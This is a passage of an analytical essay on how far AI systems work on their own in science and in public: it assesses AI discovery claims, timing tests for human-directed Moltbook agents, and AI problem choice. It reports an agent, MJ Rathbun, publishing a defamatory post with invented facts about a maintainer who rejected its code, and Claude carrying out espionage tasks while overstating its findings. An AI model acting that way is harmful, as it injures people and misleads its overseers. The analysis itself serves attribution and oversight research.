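| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate in synthesis, where it interprets its findings and would normally report a new discovery. A reader who knows only that 79% of the statements overall were accurate will probably trust its conclusions too much. But the sample included only 19 synthesis statements, of which 11 were accurate, and that result is compatible with a true accuracy rate anywhere between about 36% and 77%.

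In one of the runs, people had collected the data and chosen the question before Kosmos started. Biologists had found that activating certain brain cells in mice lowers the animals' temperature and protects their brains from injury. They had measured the chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, of mice with the same cells activated but kept warm, and of a control group. Their conclusions were still unpublished, so Kosmos could not have looked them up. Kosmos was given the measurements and asked to identify the metabolic changes that might explain the protection.

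Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as the biologists, that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of the 15 chemicals it ranked highest were also in the biologists' top 15. The sizes of the changes agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but both analyses calculated the same quantity from the same measurements, so this agreement is less impressive than Kosmos's choice of recycling from all the possible explanations. But Kosmos went too far in ruling out that the brains were making more nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't settle this, because the measurements show the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it.

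The run is good evidence that Kosmos can analyse an unfamiliar dataset without help, but much weaker evidence that it could have made the discovery alone. The biologists had already noticed the effect and had included the warm mice needed to separate the effect of cooling from that of the brain cells. Kosmos was also told in its objective to look for a metabolic explanation. Mitchener and colleagues publish the prompts and datasets, so readers can judge how much of each answer Kosmos was given.

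Kosmos's developers also asked academic collaborators how long the work would have taken them, and the average answer was about six months per run. The developers' own estimate is 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. This estimate mostly reflects how much Kosmos read and calculated. An expert who knew the field might not need to read 1,500 papers to reach the same finding.

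### Proteins that two outside laboratories tested

Physical experiments can give a much clearer result when the system predicts something specific. In the August 2026 post that also describes the chemistry job, Anthropic reports that it asked Claude to design small proteins that bind to 15 chosen targets, often an early step in developing a drug. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, compared with 10–15% in a typical project.

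This avoids several of the problems described so far. The laboratories had no part in designing the proteins, the number of designs is public, and the report includes the failures, such as one target for which none of the 90 designs worked. Anthropic also reports that it dropped a sixteenth target because the results were inconclusive. It chose two new targets so that Claude couldn't rely on already published successful designs.

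Anthropic lists what its staff did after the experiment began: they approved requests such as network access, fixed infrastructure and ordered the finished designs. It also published the prompt, which is about 30,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a short book. Most of the human expertise would have come in through the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that Claude can carry out a protein-design project unsupervised when it has extensive written guidance, and anyone can read that guidance to see how much expertise it supplied.

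### Anthropic's disputed enzyme system

A month later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), dated 23 September, made a bolder claim with a less complete record. It announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. They occur in jumbo phages, a group of viruses that infect bacteria, next to a row of repeated DNA sequences. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system whose repeats also looked like a curiosity before biologists adapted the system for gene editing.

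According to the Chinese news report *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), the search began with one prompt asking Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases in a huge collection of DNA sequences. About 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 of these enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case on for human review.

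Anthropic's scientists then did laboratory experiments and found that the phages turn the repeats into a set of distinct RNAs. The technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, calls the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. The experiments show that the repeats are active, but not what the system does. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, reviewed the work for Anthropic and called it "genuinely intriguing", but his opinion of the finding isn't evidence about who made it.

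Anthropic's own documents differ on how much of the work people did. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares them. According to the announcement, the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". According to the technical report, the search ran "without human intervention", but in the analysis that followed, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The announcement's sentence may have been meant to cover only the search, but someone who read only the announcement would have the wrong idea of the project as a whole.

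### The work in Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the enzymes. He had come across them in 2022, and his team had been studying them since then without publishing. The team had nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had also shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, reports that Claude's finding matched the team's work.

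Mestre was first concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on what his team had typed, though he doesn't allege deliberate copying. Hunt (2026), in the CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that by 8 October Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to those transcripts. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, who had published nothing, because the system could have been new to the literature but already familiar to some biologists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic also acknowledged in its announcement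 that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so the new part is the repeats and the neighbouring gene that goes with them.

Different records would test each of these claims:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervened in the search | Transcripts of all 949 agent sessions, and a list of any earlier trial runs |
| People guided the search more than Anthropic suggested | The starting prompt and its drafts, the harness's instructions, and staff messages about what to look for |
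| Claude noticed the repeats by itself | The session in which an agent first mentions them, with everything the agent had been told |
| Claude learned about the enzymes from the Copenhagen team | The team's account settings, and a list of the data used to train the model |
| The Copenhagen team knew about the repeats first | Its dated notebooks, drafts and conversations with Claude |

The last of these should be the easiest to settle. If Anthropic still has the team's conversations, it has dated evidence of what the team knew, and the team could give an outsider permission to read it.

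The training question is also simpler than in the Navier–Stokes dispute, where OpenAI couldn't rule out that user data played a part. Anthropic has ruled it out completely, so a single Copenhagen conversation in the training data would prove it wrong. An auditor would still have to ask whether "user transcripts" includes summaries of conversations or other data Anthropic derived from them.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. Anyone who reads the right stretch of the phages' DNA can see the repeats, so two teams could easily notice them independently. As with similar proofs, arbitrary shared details would be better evidence. An auditor could search the agents' transcripts for the word "jumbotron", or check whether the agents and the Copenhagen team had drawn the same arbitrary boundaries around the enzyme family.

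Yoon and colleagues offer unusual evidence in Claude's favour. They examined the internal workings of the model, a version called Mythos 5, and attribute its recognition of the repeats to signals that respond to repeated DNA. If these signals respond to repeats of any kind, the model didn't need to remember anything about these particular enzymes to notice that something was odd. This doesn't explain how an agent came to be reading that stretch of DNA. To judge that, a reader would need to know whether Claude chose the criteria for narrowing 200,000 enzymes to 20 or found them in its instructions.

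Someone could test the model's ability without the private records by inserting invented repeats beside a few other enzymes in the database and running the search again with the same prompt. Nobody can have discussed these repeats with Claude, so if the agents flagged them, the September result could be explained without a leak, though a leak would still be possible. The original search used about 216 million tokens, so running it ten more times would take about 2.2 billion.

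Mestre's suspicion about human guidance is harder to assess because it could mean several things. Anthropic has never hidden that somebody there chose to look at reverse transcriptases, which had already led to useful tools. People also reviewed the agents' reports and decided that ART deserved months of attention, or at least a set of laboratory experiments. If Mestre means that people directed much of the later analysis, the technical report supports that. He may instead mean that somebody pointed the agents towards jumbo phages or repeated DNA. Anthropic denies this, and the first things to check would be the starting prompt and the harness's instructions.

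The discovery is still incomplete, whoever deserves the credit for it. Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage. Finding out will take more laboratory work, and Anthropic's human scientists still do all of it.

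## How can one tell whether an agent acting in public was directed by a person?

When an agent posts on social media or sends code to strangers, outsiders often don't know who runs it or who holds its transcripts. Its owner may be anonymous, its instructions are on a private computer, and anyone with the account's key can post through it without using a model. Anthropic and the Copenhagen biologists disagree about the enzyme discovery, but in that case everyone knows who ran the search and who holds the transcripts.

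An agent's post can read the same whether or not a person directed it. Suppose an agent's account publishes a manifesto demanding voting rights for AI systems. The agent may have picked the subject itself during a routine visit to the site. Its owner may have put "you care deeply about AI rights" in its instructions a month earlier, or typed "post something about voting" just before it posted. Or the owner may have written the manifesto and pasted it in.

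### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit and intended only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools on its owner's computer and runs it on a schedule. Within days, accounts were posting about their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and calling humans obsolete. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems had started to form a society.

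The security company Wiz found that anyone could read or change Moltbook's database. Its report *Hacking Moltbook* counts 1.5 million account keys but only about 17,000 people behind them, or 88 accounts per person. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli describing the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". According to 404 Media, the open database also let anyone take over any agent and post as it. A post might therefore have come from someone other than the agent or its owner.

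The figure of 88 is easy to misread because most of the accounts had not posted and ownership was very uneven. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had posted anything by 2 February. In the data behind *MoltGraph* (2026), one X account had 2,328 agents linked to it, and the next largest had four. Owning many agents also doesn't mean writing their posts, since someone with 88 active agents would have less time to write for each than someone with one.

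Owners can influence what agents post without writing the posts themselves. OpenClaw agents read a description of their personality from a file called SOUL.md, where owners can write whatever they like. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore calls a Moltbook agent a "programmable persona". Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents' posts with their owners' tweets on 43 features, such as topics, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than chance would explain on 37 of these features, though the strongest correlation was only 0.17. The resemblance also appeared in agents whose owners had given them no public description, so some of it probably came from earlier conversations or files on the owner's computer.

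Moltbook's staff also steered the agents. Agents regularly fetched instructions from the site's server, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) identified six changes to these instructions in 40 days. After one redesign, daily posts halved. The instructions suggested sharing something the agent had helped its human with, which explains the fashion for posts about "my human".

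### Reading the timestamps

None of this identifies which posts an owner had asked for. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from their timing. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who prompts it on a whim will disturb the rhythm. The method has four steps:

1. Take the times of an account's posts, leaving out its comments, which may be reactions to other accounts. Skip accounts with fewer than five posts.
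2. Calculate the gap between each post and the next, and drop gaps of under a second as duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. The result is the coefficient of variation, or CoV.
4. Classify the account as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as mixed if it is in between.

For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours average 4 hours and have a CoV of about 0.16. Gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 10, 0.5 and 9 hours also average 4 hours but have a CoV of about 1.1.

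Li collected 226,938 posts from two weeks in January and February. Of the 55,932 agents in the data, 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. The method labelled 15.3% of those 9,838 autonomous, 29.9% mixed and 54.8% human-influenced.

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had gone viral, including consciousness and the crustacean religion. Li could classify only four of these six accounts with the timing test, and none of the four was clearly autonomous. Li concludes that people drove most of the viral stories. But the test labels only 15% of accounts autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time.

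### How a timer can look like a person

The test relies on agents with a timer posting regularly, but the timer only wakes the agent, which may then decide not to post. Li describes a cycle of four hours or more, while Zerhoudi and colleagues give OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and has a one-in-eight chance of posting each time. It will post every four hours on average, but the gaps between its posts will have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.94, so it will be classified as mixed even if its owner was not involved. For a CoV below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of the occasions it wakes.

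A break in service causes a bigger error. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, by Li's count, after the security breach. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, but one of its 20 gaps between posts is the 44-hour outage, its CoV is about 1.45 and the test classifies it as human-influenced. Li describes no step that removes the outage. In two shorter periods after the restart, the test labelled 48% and 39% of accounts autonomous, compared with 15% over the full two weeks. This difference would be expected if the outage had distorted the overall figure, though accounts also have less time to become irregular in a shorter period.

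Li's main check on the method relies on the same outage. Moltbook had cancelled every account's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li takes this as evidence that human-operated accounts came back first. But elsewhere Li writes that scheduled agents resumed before their owners did. The dates are also inconsistent. The start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart, and Luo and colleagues' data include posts from 2 February, when the site was supposedly down. Li admits to working under extreme time pressure and without any accounts whose true status was known.

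Irregular timing can also come from fast software. Using a cut-off of 0.7 and counting comments as well as posts, Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 99 of the 100 most active accounts as irregular. One of them had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is faster than anyone can type. A person can just as easily produce regular timing by writing a week's posts on Sunday and having a program release one every four hours.

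Different timing tests also give different results for the same accounts. Luo and colleagues applied Li's threshold to their sample and flagged 2,142 accounts as human-influenced, just over half of the roughly 4,200 that had enough posts for either test. A second test, based on signs of a human routine such as long breaks and few posts at night, flagged only 942, or 23%.

Timing is most useful when the gaps between posts are very short. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, points to an agent, Dominus, which posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Lewis considers such gaps enough to rule out human puppeteering. They rule out someone typing the comments into the site one by one, but Dominus's owner could still have told it to join every thread about consciousness.

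Four other accounts in Li's data illustrate how a person can control automated accounts. They produced 32% of all the comments Li had collected by 5 February, and when they commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets that borrows Li's method, refers only to "automation-consistent behavior", and the timing can't support a stronger claim. A better test of the method would be to run a few hundred agents, prompt half of them by hand, and see how many it classifies correctly.

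### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

One well-documented case involves Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun asked the project to accept a small speed improvement through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Willison (2026), Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts.

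The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often and manage its own schedule. Most of the operator's later messages were short, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

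The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. But the operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which seems to be missing a "not" after "did" and presumably is the opposite of what the operator meant.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and "Don't be an asshole". The file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator doesn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. Those lines seem the most relevant to the attack, and either the operator or the agent could have written them. Dated copies of the file would show when they appeared and might show who added them.

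GitHub's public records give some independent evidence. In an earlier post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used them to show that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. That pattern is good evidence that software was running the account. But the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point during that time, and nobody but the operator has logs of what the agent did outside GitHub.

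Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat session. Besides the long stretch of activity, he points out that the agent's posts came too fast for a person and read like AI text, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different voice. These are good reasons to doubt that a person wrote the attack, but they are weak evidence of whether someone asked for it. For the 5% estimate, Shambaugh cites Li's study as showing that humans produced 54% of Moltbook activity. Li's figure is the share of frequently posting accounts with irregular timing, so it gives the estimate little support.

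Even if Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, people did a lot to make the attack possible. The operator gave a combative agent a blog and told it not to ask before replying. One could estimate how much the agent's instruction file mattered by giving the same instructions to several models in a closed test, rejecting their code 100 times, and counting the attacks with and without the line "Don't stand down". The test would have to include models from different companies because the operator had switched between them.

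### What does "80 to 90%" measure?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation against about 30 organisations by a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state. Anthropic says that people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work independently. Unlike the operator in the Rathbun case, the people behind this operation have said nothing about it.

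The percentage depends on what counts as work. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which should include planning and supervision. Tactical work presumably excludes these, so the AI's share of tactical work and the human share of total effort may not be parts of the same total. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes a shorter Anthropic post that makes a broader claim, that AI performed "80-90% of the campaign".

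Suppose that in one operation, software takes 1,000 actions and people make ten decisions about whom to target and whether to proceed (these numbers are invented). The software's share is 99% if all actions and decisions count equally, but zero if only those ten decisions count. Eigner and colleagues refused to calculate an "AI share" for this reason.

Anthropic inferred its figure from the operation's speed, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations per second. As on Moltbook, such speed rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't show whether Claude's share was 85% or 60%. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only what happened in Claude, so it couldn't have measured the hours people spent planning elsewhere or checking Claude's results. They had to check carefully because Claude often overstated what it had found.

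The report includes neither logs nor a rule for counting tasks. CyberScoop describes experts as divided over AI's role in such operations, and reports that Anthropic's Jacob Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence pointing to China. Some security researchers asked for indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have entered their systems. These would help confirm that the campaign took place, but they wouldn't support the percentage. To support it, Anthropic would have to define what counts as a tactical task and publish the number of tasks, human messages and approvals. An outside expert could check the counts against the private logs without revealing how the attacks worked.

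### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's testimony | The operator | Private messages and intentions | The operator may lie or forget |
| Instruction files | The operator, and often the agent | The agent's standing aims and personality | They can change without a trace, and they leave out live messages |
| Platform logs | The site | What the account did, and when | They don't show what anyone told the agent |
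| Timing | Anyone with the timestamps | Ruling out a person typing each post | It doesn't show who chose the content |
| Account identity | The site and the operator | Finding someone to question | Other people may have the key |

Two pieces of evidence are much stronger together if different people control them. Rathbun's operator published a version of SOUL.md that matches the one on Rathbun's blog, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could post to the blog, so the match adds little. GitHub's activity record is stronger evidence because the operator couldn't easily rewrite it.

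Proving who operates an agent is easier than proving what they told it to do. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A matching post shows who controls the account now, but not what instructions they gave the agent earlier.

The companies that host the models may have the best evidence, because every request they receive contains the instructions and messages that the model is answering. Any copies they kept would be independent of the operator. In the Rathbun case, the operator spread the work over several companies so that none of them saw everything. A model running on the operator's own computer leaves no such record unless the operator keeps a signed log of the kind described earlier.

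### Why operators may shade the truth either way

An operator can gain a lot by exaggerating an agent's independence. A strange post attracts more attention if people think nobody asked for it, and attention can be worth money. Li reports that a cryptocurrency linked to the excitement over Moltbook rose by 1,800%. Someone also launched a Rathbun coin within two hours of Shambaugh's story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent. An operator can also deflect blame by claiming that the agent acted on its own.

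In other situations, people have reason to deny that the agent acted alone. Lewis describes an agent called Tom, which Wikipedia blocked from editing after volunteers had asked whether a human was behind it. The owner of such an agent might save the account by claiming to have made the edits personally. A programmer whose agent finds an important bug may call it a tool and take the credit, and a company that sells agents to cautious customers may exaggerate how closely its staff supervise them. The same operator could take credit for a bug the agent found and blame the agent for an insult it posted.

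A statement is therefore more believable when it damages the reputation of the person making it. Rathbun's operator admitted that they told the agent to reply without asking first and that they did not review the attack before it appeared. These admissions are embarrassing, which makes the statement somewhat more believable, but admitting carelessness is much less damaging than admitting to ordering a personal attack. The operator's messages from the eight hours before the attack would be far better evidence, especially if they came from the model companies' records.

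## Can AI systems choose worthwhile problems for themselves?

AI systems can already propose plausible research problems within a field someone gives them. It is much less clear whether they can pick the important ones. Most of the celebrated results of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence either way, because a person chose the problem.

### Four degrees of choice

A system may choose a problem from a list people drew up, vary a problem it was given, propose a new problem within a set field, or decide which field or aim to pursue. Many systems don't get to choose even from a list.

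| What the system chooses | Example | What people had already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The eigenweights, every First Proof solution | The exact problem |
| A problem from a human list | Few clear cases | The list |
| A variation on a given problem | Claude's 67.2% result about the zeta function | The original problem |
| A new problem within a set field | The AI Scientist, Anthropic's enzyme search | The field, and often the tools and the form of the result |
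| The field or the aim | Agents that get no task | The tools and the wording of the prompt |

AI systems rarely select problems from a list because developers usually run them on the whole list. Google gave Aletheia all 700 Erdős problems, and OpenAI's October model apparently worked through all of its roughly 4,000 problems, so neither system had to decide which were worth the effort.

People also do much of the work of varying a problem. FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used it on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It was the researchers who noticed a symmetry in one of its programs and decided to narrow the search to sets with that symmetry. This led to the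 largest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years.

In the natural sciences, too, people specified the objective and the test of success for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which searches for stable crystals, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

An agent that is free to choose its own problem may still choose one that isn't worthwhile, such as counting the vowels in a telephone directory.

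### How the AI Scientist picks an idea

Sakana's AI Scientist, whose papers went through peer review, chooses problems within a subfield of machine learning that the user names. A language model proposes research directions, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experiment plan, and adds them to a growing archive. In the version that starts from human-written code, the model also scores each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches a database of papers for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too close to existing work. The version without starting code writes proposals more like a paper's abstract and consults the literature while drafting them.

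By then people have already picked the subfield or workshop theme, listed ten example datasets, limited the running time, and decided that the result should be a machine-learning paper. In one prompt, they also instruct the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish something significant. The interestingness score is also weak evidence, because the model scores its own proposals. Yamada and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures.

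One of The AI Scientist's ideas did interest human researchers. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns the general rule. The AI Scientist wrote a paper proposing to study this by tracking how far a description of the network could be compressed. Months later, DeMoss and colleagues published *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, which Dharna and colleagues describe as effectively the same idea, explored in more depth and better executed. Jeff Clune, an author of both the AI Scientist paper and *AI Finds A Way*, speculated that the people and the machine had reached similar hypotheses from the same existing knowledge.

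When other people independently decide to work on a question, that is better evidence of its worth than a model's score. But the AI Scientist had produced hundreds of papers, and somebody noticed this match afterwards. A person had probably also pointed it towards grokking, since it took in code on a topic and proposed related ideas. To judge its choices, one would have to check how many of its other ideas researchers also took up.

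### What happens when people carry out the ideas?

The most informative comparison of AI and human ideas comes from two linked experiments at Stanford University. In the first, experts rated 49 human and 49 AI proposals on seven topics in language-model research without knowing who had written them. They found the AI proposals more novel and about equally feasible. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the competition was uneven because each human contributed a single idea. The AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

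The second experiment tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea from a topic they had said they preferred. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The scores run from 1 to 10:

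| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell far more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but reviews of the same paper are not. When Si and colleagues count each idea once, the lead could be due to chance.

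So the experiment shows that experts who read only the proposals overrated the AI's ideas, but it doesn't establish that people had better ones. Scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to do slightly worse. This is a problem for anyone who wants to test a system's choices by asking a panel which proposals look good.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the leading models, which may well have better ideas and can also test more of them. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes software that carries out hundreds of model-written ideas in parallel and uses the results to guide the search for new ones. This removes the most expensive part of the Stanford design, though people still chose the two research problems and the scores to improve.

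### What kinds of problem do models prefer?

When models have to find a gap in the literature themselves, they tend to propose connecting things that already exist. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, identified four to eight earlier works behind each, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same works. A need to bridge separate lines of work was the starting point for 12% of the human ideas, compared with 47–64% of the models' ideas.

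The prompt may explain part of the difference between the models and the human authors. It told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which invites an answer that joins the papers together, and the human authors had no such prompt. An easy way to check would be to rerun the test, asking instead for "the most important question these papers leave open".

Models are also better at finding the general problem than the specific question. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the references and research direction behind 152 papers from leading conferences, all of which appeared after its training data ended. Its best idea for each paper fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem, but only 16% about the gap in existing research and 12% about the method. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and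 colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written from literature with a 2025 cutoff, with what researchers published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the research communities' ideas.

Both tests reward a system for choosing what people chose, so a predictable proposal would score higher than a brilliant one that nobody else had thought of. They measure whether a system shares human researchers' taste, which is useful to know but isn't the same as having good judgement.

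The Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project in Zurich has produced 912 economics papers in which AI models chose a policy question, collected data and wrote up the results. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026; not the Li who studied Moltbook) compares them with 41 human papers from two leading journals. The human papers won 83% of head-to-head comparisons, and Li attributes 71% of the quality gap to the ideas and 29% to the execution.

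That split is less reliable than it looks. It matches what you get by adding two statistical differences, 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, and taking each as a share of the total, but different AI models judged the ideas and the execution. The models that judged the ideas had learned from publication decisions, so they may favour whatever prestigious journals tend to publish. Those journals had also selected the human papers but not the AI papers. A fairer comparison would use unselected working papers by economists.

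Li's simplest finding is more convincing. Three-quarters of the AI papers, but only 24% of the human papers, used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that didn't. People had built the APE system to search for such policy changes, so they were partly responsible for its narrow choice of questions.

### Agents with no task

Researchers can give a system no task to see what it does with the widest choice. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with a prompt that included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agents could save notes and send messages to an operator, but couldn't run code or act on the outside world. Each run had ten cycles, and the text from one cycle fed into the next.

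In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. In four it designed experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. xAI's Grok 4 was the only model whose runs included all three behaviours.

One o3 agent began with ant colonies, which find good routes by following chemical trails. It proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, turned this into an algorithm, analysed a small case, and wrote a Python simulation. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the code step by step and found four bugs. Nobody had mentioned ants or algorithms, so the agent chose both the field and the problem itself. Szeider doesn't report any check of whether the idea was new or useful.

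The prompt steered the agents, even though it set no task. It called the agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it existed in cycles, and said it must choose what to explore. An agent that explores, or muses about existing in cycles, is partly following the prompt. The operator also answered questions, and led one Opus agent to change direction by challenging its use of Gödel's theorems. Szeider set the models' randomness very low, so three runs of the same model were likely to be similar anyway. Running each model hundreds of times, with differently worded prompts and no operator, would show which of these habits come from the model itself.

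### Whose choice is it?

Some people would argue that even the ant project wasn't the agent's own choice, because people picked the training data, rewarded some kinds of answer over others, and wrote the prompt. On this view, a choice that follows entirely from what people put into a system is really those people's choice.

Human researchers' choices have outside causes too. A doctoral student may study fluid equations because of a gifted teacher, a supervisor's grant and the topic's popularity. If a choice with outside causes didn't count as the researcher's own, no one would ever have chosen a research problem.

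A defender of the argument can answer that nobody designed the student, whereas a company deliberately shapes its model. This difference matters for deciding who is responsible if the model chooses something harmful. But deliberate shaping is a matter of degree, since a doctoral programme also tries to change what students find interesting. And OpenAI's staff presumably had no view about negative pheromones. Making a model that tends to start projects is very different from choosing this project.

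Asking where a choice ultimately came from therefore won't separate the interesting cases from the trivial ones. It is more useful to measure how far people had narrowed the options, and what the system's choice responds to. Suppose an agent may work on anything in geometry and picks the conjecture about floor tiles. Testers could repeat the run many times with three changes:

- They reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If the agent now picks something unrelated, the wording was doing much of the choosing.
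- They add an article from 1983 that proves the conjecture. An agent with good reasons for its choice should drop the problem.
- They add evidence that a different conjecture would settle ten others. A good chooser should at least consider switching.

None of these tests requires a theory of free will, and one could run them on people too.

### Why a good choice is hard to score

A choice that responds to reasons may still be a poor one, and it can take decades to find out whether it was. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers thought impossible. Other scientists were hostile for years, but Shechtman received a Nobel Prize for the discovery 29 years after making it. A panel in 1983 might have rated further work on it a waste of time.

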